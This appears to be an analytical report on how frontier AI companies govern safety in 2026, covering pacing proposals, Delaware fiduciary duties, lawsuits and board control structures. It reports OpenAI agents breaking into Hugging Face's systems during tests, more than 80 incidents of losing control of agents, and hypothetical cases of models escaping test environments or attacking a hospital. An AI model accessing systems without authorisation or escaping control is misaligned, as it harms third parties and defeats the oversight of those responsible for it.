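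In the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to halt on its own. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular risk reports. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

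Critics replied that a promise to pause is valuable mainly when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's argument fits the race model, in which the only company to go slowly gets the worst result, 5 points, but every rival can give the same reason for continuing. A promise to pause if named competitors verifiably did so would have addressed Anthropic's worry while still giving those competitors something to respond to. Under the rule *Time* described, Anthropic's own leaders judge whether both conditions hold.

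### Holding back Mythos

Two months after dropping that promise, Anthropic voluntarily limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. It used its lead over competitors to give defenders time to find and fix flaws. Competitors would probably develop similar hacking abilities before long, which might have been a reason for general release under the replaceability argument. But even a few months can prevent harm when people have specific work to do in that time. By June the company was offering a later model, Claude Fable 5, to customers generally, with safeguards against misuse.

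Anthropic showed limited restraint when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. It gave up sales to most customers, but its revenue was growing very fast, so this does not seem to have threatened the business. It also kept using the model internally, so the restriction probably did little to slow the development of the next one. The case shows that a company can forgo a profitable release when the danger is concrete and the delay is short, but forgoing a whole line of research would be much harder.

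### The calls of September 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He wrote that this was needed partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, as it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The break-in by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

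Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very useful for alignment research.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who work inside it much as employees do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law hindered such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

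His competitors replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Anthropic took on the first step unilaterally, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis offered only support in principle. None of the four committed that day to slowing down regardless of what the others did.

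David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal was a bid to have government write rules in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected by contrast that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Anthropic was currently winning the race. A general slowdown would tend to protect whichever company is ahead.

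An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on speed could also use their meetings to protect prices or shut out newcomers. But without a legal way to do so, the companies cannot make the binding agreement that the race model suggests they need. Government supervision of the talks would partly address both concerns.

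Competition from China also limits the plan. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. On this view, a company that wants to use that time for safety work needs some idea of how long the lead is.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, as showing that the company's business plan depends on it. He also finds in the prospectus a commitment to embedded evaluators, but to no other form of pacing unless the whole industry joins. Companies use prospectuses to warn investors of everything that could go wrong, so the passage about losing to rivals is partly legal caution. Even so, it is no longer easy for Anthropic to decide against pursuing recursive self-improvement altogether.

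### Speed limits and capability limits

By the end of November, Anthropic had done somewhat more alone than that reading of the prospectus suggested. Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any delay.

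Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that Claude might reach a critical level of capability six generations after full self-improvement begins. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and probably less, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. The main value of such a short wait may be that evaluators can easily verify it by comparing the date when training ended with the date when researchers first used the model.

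In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, figures he describes as subjective. He believes that reducing it to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, but that developers can meanwhile do a lot by themselves, including slowing down where necessary.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may be, and they would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.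 Downes (2026), a writer on learning technology, quotes these two principles in a piece with the same title and thinks they amount to saying that there are no limits.

He is right that a limit which can always move is not a permanent ceiling, but even a temporary limit could weaken the incentive to race, because a company gains less by arriving first if it must then wait while others catch up. In the two-company example, suppose that a cap reduced the racer's share of the profits from 80 points to 60. Neither company would then race, because going slowly would be worth more whether its rival went slowly (48 points, against 45 for racing) or raced (25 points, against 20).

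This works only if the cap lasts long enough for others to catch up. If the leader could pass each threshold as soon as its own safeguards were ready, most of the reward for being first would return, although companies would at least have a reason to compete on safeguards. The companies would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that companies should agree on a binding limit before they publish their scores, because a team that knows exactly how far it trails the leader also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win.

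## What the law requires of directors and officers

Executives may worry that shareholders will sue them for holding back a profitable model or for releasing a dangerous one. Whether such a suit would succeed depends mostly on Delaware law, because Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's commercial arm are all Delaware corporations, and American courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where their company is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. Delaware law gives directors a great deal of freedom to be cautious, and it protects careless directors nearly as much.

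### Care, loyalty and the benefit of the doubt

Directors and officers owe two fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and for the company's benefit instead of their own. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack cannot sue them for breach of either duty, because they do not owe these duties to outsiders.

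When a shareholder challenges a board's decision, judges start from the business judgment rule, under which they presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The shareholder has to rebut this with evidence, for instance that most of the board stood to gain personally or was grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the court will uphold any decision that had a rational purpose, even if the company lost a lot of money. Courts defer to directors because judges know less about business, and because directors would take very few risks if they had to pay for every loss.

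Even directors who breach the duty of care rarely pay damages. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The state legislature responded the next year by letting companies use their charters to exempt directors from damages for such breaches, and most large companies did so. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, according to *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide by the American law firm Akin Gump. A director who carelessly approves a dangerous training run will therefore usually owe nothing, but one who knowingly neglects the job might have to pay damages.

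The business judgment rule also protects cautious decisions. A board that delays a release can say that an accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and a court is very unlikely to second-guess the decision. So executives are usually wrong when they say that the law forces them to race.

### Two ways to fail at oversight

Many disasters happen without any board decision, because nobody told the directors about the danger. The business judgment rule does not cover a board that never considered the matter, so Delaware judges had to work out what directors must do to stay informed.

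Shareholder claims that directors failed to oversee their company began with Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. In 1996 the judge in the shareholders' suit, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to the board. He also thought such claims were possibly the hardest to win in company law. The settlement he approved gave the shareholders no money.

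Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings ("red flags"). In both cases, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court classed this as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty, so no charter can excuse it. The bank's directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though it had not worked.

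The duty applies much more clearly to misconduct than to bad business decisions. Citigroup's shareholders argued that its directors had ignored plain signs of trouble in the housing market before the bank lost billions on risky mortgages. Delaware's main corporate court, the Court of Chancery, dismissed that claim in 2009. It reasoned that signs of a failing investment differ from signs that employees are breaking the law, and that punishing directors for misjudging business risk would undo the business judgment rule.

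For more than twenty years after *Caremark*, shareholders nearly always lost suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors themselves had to try to monitor it.

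The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's directors had discussed the aircraft often, but mostly its cost, sales and production schedule. The court let the shareholders proceed on both grounds, that the board had no system for reporting on safety and that it had treated the first crash as a publicity problem instead of a warning. Both cases settled before a verdict, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million.

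In 2023 the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for problems in their own field and report serious ones upwards. The court later dismissed the suit, partly because the directors had responded to the warnings. Under the same rule, a head of security at an AI company who learned that a model had escaped its test environment would have to act on it or tell someone who could. A head of sales would probably have to speak up only if the danger were glaring.

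CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post by four advisers and academics, links each of the two kinds of failure to a kind of board. A "clueless board" leaves AI to the chief technology officer and may never set up a reporting system, while a "FOMO board" hurries to keep up with competitors and may not monitor the system it has. The post cites a 2026 survey in which only 26 per cent of directors said that their boards discussed AI at every meeting. That figure covers companies in general, and the board of a frontier company presumably discusses AI all the time. But Boeing's directors also talked constantly about aeroplanes, and discussing a product does not ensure that a board oversees its safety.

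### A board that hears nothing

Suppose an AI company has a safety team that reports on every model to the head of research, who passes none of the reports on. No board committee is responsible for safety, and three years of board minutes mention models only in discussions of cost and sales. Then a model under test breaks into a hospital network and shuts it down for four days, and several patients die. The company pays $800 million in settlements.

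A shareholder who wants to sue the directors would first ask to see the board's records, which Delaware law gives shareholders a limited right to inspect. A 2025 amendment largely confined that right to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. The change makes it harder to find an ignored warning in an email, but it does less to protect a board that received no reports, because gaps in the minutes are the best evidence against such a board.

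The suit would be derivative, meaning the shareholder brings it on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Because directors normally decide whether their company sues, the shareholder must also show that at least half of them could not judge the matter impartially. In an oversight case, this usually means giving detailed reasons to think those directors acted in bad faith and so face a real threat of liability.

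If no safety statute covers the test, the directors will rely on Citigroup and call the accident a business risk that went badly. The shareholder will cite Marchand, since controlling its models is as central to this company as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations. In the closest precedent without such rules, the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds in 2022. Hackers had used the company's software to reach as many as 18,000 of its customers, and the shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. But the company had not broken any law, and the board had at least assigned cybersecurity to committees, even if those committees did little. The claim against the invented company is stronger because its board had no safety reporting at all, but a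 judge could well dismiss it too.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation in Hamburg, offers shareholders a way around this difficulty. It argues that boards must monitor product safety, and can no longer dismiss it as ordinary business risk, after verdicts like the one against Meta and YouTube. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The argument is a sensible extension of Marchand, but Delaware's courts have not yet adopted it. Oversight cases depend on what directors knew, and a jury can find a company negligent even if nobody knowingly broke a rule.

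The shareholder has a considerably stronger case if the company is subject to a safety statute like SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A board that made no effort to find out whether the company was obeying a law central to its business looks much like Blue Bell's. The suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss, and most defendants settle at that point. Directors who knew of violations and let them continue would be even worse off. In *Massey Energy* (2011), about a mining company that repeatedly broke safety laws, the Court of Chancery held that directors may not let a company break the law for profit, even if the expected fine is smaller than the gain.

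Even with a statute, the shareholder would have to connect the board's failure to the company's losses and prove bad faith, not mere incompetence. Regular safety briefings might have defeated the claim, even if they were too thin to prevent the accident, because judges ask whether directors made an honest effort at oversight, not whether it was effective. Akin Gump points out that rules on audit committees and codes of ethics give directors a baseline in other areas, but not for AI.

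### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Elon Musk's xAI gave up that status in Nevada after about a year. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty resembles Freeman's stakeholder theory, except that the people affected have no right to enforce the duty.

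The test for a balancing decision is very lenient. Directors pass if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $2 billion and somewhat increase the danger of attacks on hospitals. A board that studied the question could probably release the model, delay it for three months or withhold it, and pass the test in each case. Since 2020, Delaware law has not treated a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore usually exempt them from damages.

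Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26 per cent at roughly $130 billion. At that valuation, 2 per cent of OpenAI's commercial arm would cost about $10 billion. Microsoft, with about 27 per cent, could sue, but few others could without joining forces. Anthropic's listing on the stock market made the threshold far easier to meet there, since many investment funds can hold $2 million of its shares. (A shareholder bringing an ordinary oversight claim does not have to meet the threshold.)

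Investors who have the right to sue rarely have a reason to. A shareholder who forced a company to give up profit for the public's sake would pay for the lawsuit and then own less valuable shares. As a result, Delaware's courts have almost never had to apply the balancing test.

The main legal effect of the public benefit corporation form is to let directors weigh other aims against profit. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a defensive measure that the controllers of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site as a community service. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not pursue such an aim at the shareholders' expense. Anthropic's directors can openly trade profit for public safety without claiming that doing so will raise profits later, and the same test would protect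 them if they openly traded some safety for profit.

### Charities and *Musk v. OpenAI*

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce that purpose, even though they are the intended beneficiaries. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and California, where it is based, act on their behalf.

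Attorneys general can have considerable influence without going to court. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for about a year before it converted its commercial arm in 2025. One of the terms they obtained requires the commercial arm's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security, so the ordinary balancing duty no longer applies to those questions. Enforcement still depends on two elected officials who have many other responsibilities and lack their own AI laboratories.

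Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its purpose himself. He sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. A jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from bringing a case, since they were not parties to his. One difficulty with relying on private plaintiffs is that those rich enough to fight OpenAI over its mission may have other reasons for wanting to weaken it, and Musk ran a competing AI company.

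### Suing the company from outside

People who cannot enforce a director's duties may still be able to sue the company. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the case a class action, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, describes a claim that LASST brought on its own behalf. The claim seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and does not seek damages.

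LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over business practices that break another law. LASST says OpenAI broke the state's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. The agents plainly lacked permission, so the dispute is likely to centre on whether OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence, it cites OpenAI's decision to run its hacking tests without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

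OpenAI might answer that the agents acted by themselves. Against this, LASST cites a law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law removes a defence, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the attack was coming. An engineer who switches off a filter for a test does not necessarily expect the model to attack another company. LASST's case would be stronger if it could show that staff had raised the danger beforehand. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack.

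LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss from the break-in, because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

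On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case against the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial arm, alleging that they had misled the public about their safeguards and that their testing was a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Foreseeability should be easier to prove than the knowledge LASST's main claim requires. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

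Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. California's courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person misled, which could make the total much larger. Bonta also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models.

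Outsiders can also sue individual officers, but not for breaching duties owed to the company. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide blame ChatGPT's design. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* highlights an allegation that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor, and connects the case to the officers' duty recognised in the McDonald's decision. A shareholder could present that allegation as an ignored red flag. The parents are not suing on OpenAI's behalf, so they must show that a defective product or the defendants' own negligence caused their son's death.

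### Harm that costs the company nothing

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and criminals use the model to steal $2 billion from strangers' bank accounts, but nobody can prove which model they used. The company has broken no law, pays no compensation and keeps its customers. Its shareholders have no loss to recover in an oversight suit. If it is a public benefit corporation, shareholders could in principle complain that the directors struck the wrong balance between profit and other people's interests, but they would gain nothing, and the victims cannot make that complaint.

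Outsiders also spend money guarding against attacks that never happen. If a hospital hires more security staff because an AI company's agents might escape, Delaware law gives it no claim against that company's directors. Bonta argues in his complaint that the public should not have to bear such costs. His nuisance claim is the most likely of these lawsuits to address them, because a judge who accepts it can order a company to remove a danger without waiting for every victim to prove a loss. A California appeals court upheld an order of this kind against makers of lead paint in 2017, but by then the paint had been poisoning children for decades.

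## Who appoints, removes and overrules the board

Courts will uphold almost any honest and informed decision by a board, so the outcome of a dispute over safety usually depends on who chose the directors. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model that would earn $2 billion, but four of the seven directors think it is too dangerous. They can order a delay and dismiss him if he ignores it. But if he or his allies can replace those four directors at the next vote, the new board can approve the release.

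In most listed companies, an investor who owns a tenth of the shares casts a tenth of the votes. Nearly all the leading American AI companies have separated votes from ownership, giving the extra power to founders, a trust or a charity, depending on the company.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion in all. The buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October.

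| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of general votes in total | Yes |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| **F** (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
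| **T** (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That is roughly 1.4 per cent of the company each, so the seven together own about a tenth of Anthropic but cast just over half of the general votes. Issuing new shares cannot dilute the Class F vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake and would keep control after doing so.

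The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. One was empty in late October 2026. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees elect their own successors and choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but they have no vote on general shareholder matters.

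The trust gained its power to choose directors gradually. At first it could choose one of five, and it was to choose a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, as its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. These include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops.

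### Three votes at Anthropic

To replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, a majority of the directors would have to vote against him. The trustees have no vote on the question themselves, but with every seat filled, the four directors they choose would be enough. In late October only six seats were filled. The trust had chosen three of the directors: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The others were Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the board divided along those lines, the vote would be tied and Amodei would keep his job. (Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties, loops found, but not where he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would here.)

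Anthropic's trust could have avoided this weakness. The company announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston points out that a resignation in May left three trust appointees and three other directors. Five months later the trustees still had not filled the seat, which the trust needs for a majority.

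The founders decide elections for the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if every other Class A shareholder voted against their candidates, the founders would win by at least 50.1 per cent to 49.9. The prospectus warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Outside shareholders would gain real influence only if the founders disagreed. Any four of the seven founders can direct the whole Class F vote. If three supported a candidate, three opposed her and one abstained, the Class F vote would instead be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

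The founders lose control once the number of them in their holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace most of the board, even if the trust were also gone.

Abolishing the trust is much harder than electing a director. It lasts until 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it chooses to dissolve with the board's approval, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The founders' 50.1 per cent is therefore not enough to abolish it. Their own ordinary shares would provide most of the just over 15 per cent needed to block an attempt by others.

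AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, warned in an older critique that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. That was a serious worry when a few large investors owned much of the company. Now that shares are spread among the public, gathering 85 per cent of them against the trust's wishes would be very difficult. But outsiders cannot judge all the trust's powers from the charter alone. In early October 2026, loops noted, neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement that seems to bind it was public.

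### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The prospectus's cover allows for this, saying that the trust "generally" elects and removes its directors and that employees' shares vote on "certain limited matters". According to TechCrunch's account, as 凤凰网 relays it, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote.

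On this account, Mowshowitz's claim is right about one seat, but one seat may be enough to decide a vote. Suppose the designated director joins the three directors whom the founders elected in approving a release that the trust's other three directors oppose. The trust tries to replace the designated director, but the nominating committee refuses, the employees back the committee, and the director stays. The founders' side keeps its four-to-three majority, although the trust nominally chose four of the seven directors.

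The founders and employees could not do much more than that. They have no say over the trust's other three directors, and they cannot put their own candidate in the designated seat without the trust's nomination. The founders also cannot call the employee vote themselves, because the nominating committee has to refuse the trust first. One founder, Daniela Amodei, is on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL reports that Anthropic can use this exemption to include her because the trust controls its board.

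There is a decent argument for giving employees this vote, since they know far more about the company than investors do and many joined because of its stated concern for safety. But they also own shares, work for the founders and might lose money from a long delay. Their vote in a safety dispute between the trust and their managers would show which of these influences is stronger.

### The charity that controls OpenAI

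OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added a commercial arm to raise money. It planned to end the charity's control of that arm, but dropped the idea in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general. Since the restructuring that October, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held 26 per cent of the commercial arm.

With a 26 per cent stake, the Foundation would lose many ordinary shareholder votes. Its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, which Stokel-Walker traces to a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. If the directors insisted on a release that the Foundation thought unsafe, the Foundation could replace them all, whatever the other shareholders wanted. On paper, this gives it considerably more power than Anthropic's trust has.

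The difficulty is that nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company when the restructuring took effect. A director who approved a launch on the company's board would have to decide, as a director of the charity, whether to remove herself for it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives better protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mostly handing out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

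The attorneys general tried to limit the problem by setting conditions on board membership. Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. One of them must chair the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, filled that role from the start. Paul Christiano became a Foundation director in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

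Two independent directors can ask awkward questions and record objections in the minutes, but they cannot remove anyone if the directors who sit on both boards vote together. Some overlap is useful because the charity's directors need to know about the company's plans to supervise them. But Kolter and Christiano show that directors can get information without a vote on the company's board, so there is little reason for the overlap to be as large as it was in 2025.

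These terms may also change. The corporate law scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure prevented it from going public at a reasonable valuation. He said that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants." Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of major changes in OpenAI's governance, which gives her a chance to object. Public officials, rather than the Foundation's directors, may turn out to be the main defenders of the Foundation's powers.

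### Founders with the last word

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes through shares with extra voting rights, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. His position is close to that of someone who owns 13 per cent of a company in shares with ten votes each, while everyone else's shares have one vote. For every 100 shares, that person has 130 votes and everyone else has 87, which gives him 60 per cent of the total. Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could elect a new board to reappoint him.

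Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet through shares with ten votes each. Neither is still an executive, so they could act as a check on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and through him on Google DeepMind. They would have to act together, since neither has a majority alone.

xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX also has two classes of share, which give Musk far more influence than an ordinary investor with the same stake would have. None of these three companies has a trust or charity with the right to choose most of the directors. If Zuckerberg thinks a model safe enough to release, the company's safety staff and directors can advise him, but nobody inside the company can overrule him for long.

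### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The best evidence on whether a board can remove a determined chief executive comes from OpenAI in November 2023, before any of its present arrangements existed. The charity's board then governed the whole organisation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

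On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that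 Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed.

The directors reversed their decision without being outvoted or ordered to by a court. They gave way because an AI company is worth very little without its researchers, and OpenAI's staff could have continued similar work at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to much of its technology. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. It is impossible to say how many signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many to protect their savings.

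The directors also made mistakes that another board could avoid. They had not prepared a successor whom the staff would accept, and they gave the staff no evidence to judge the decision by. A board that dismissed a chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result, and showed the staff that result, might keep many of its employees.

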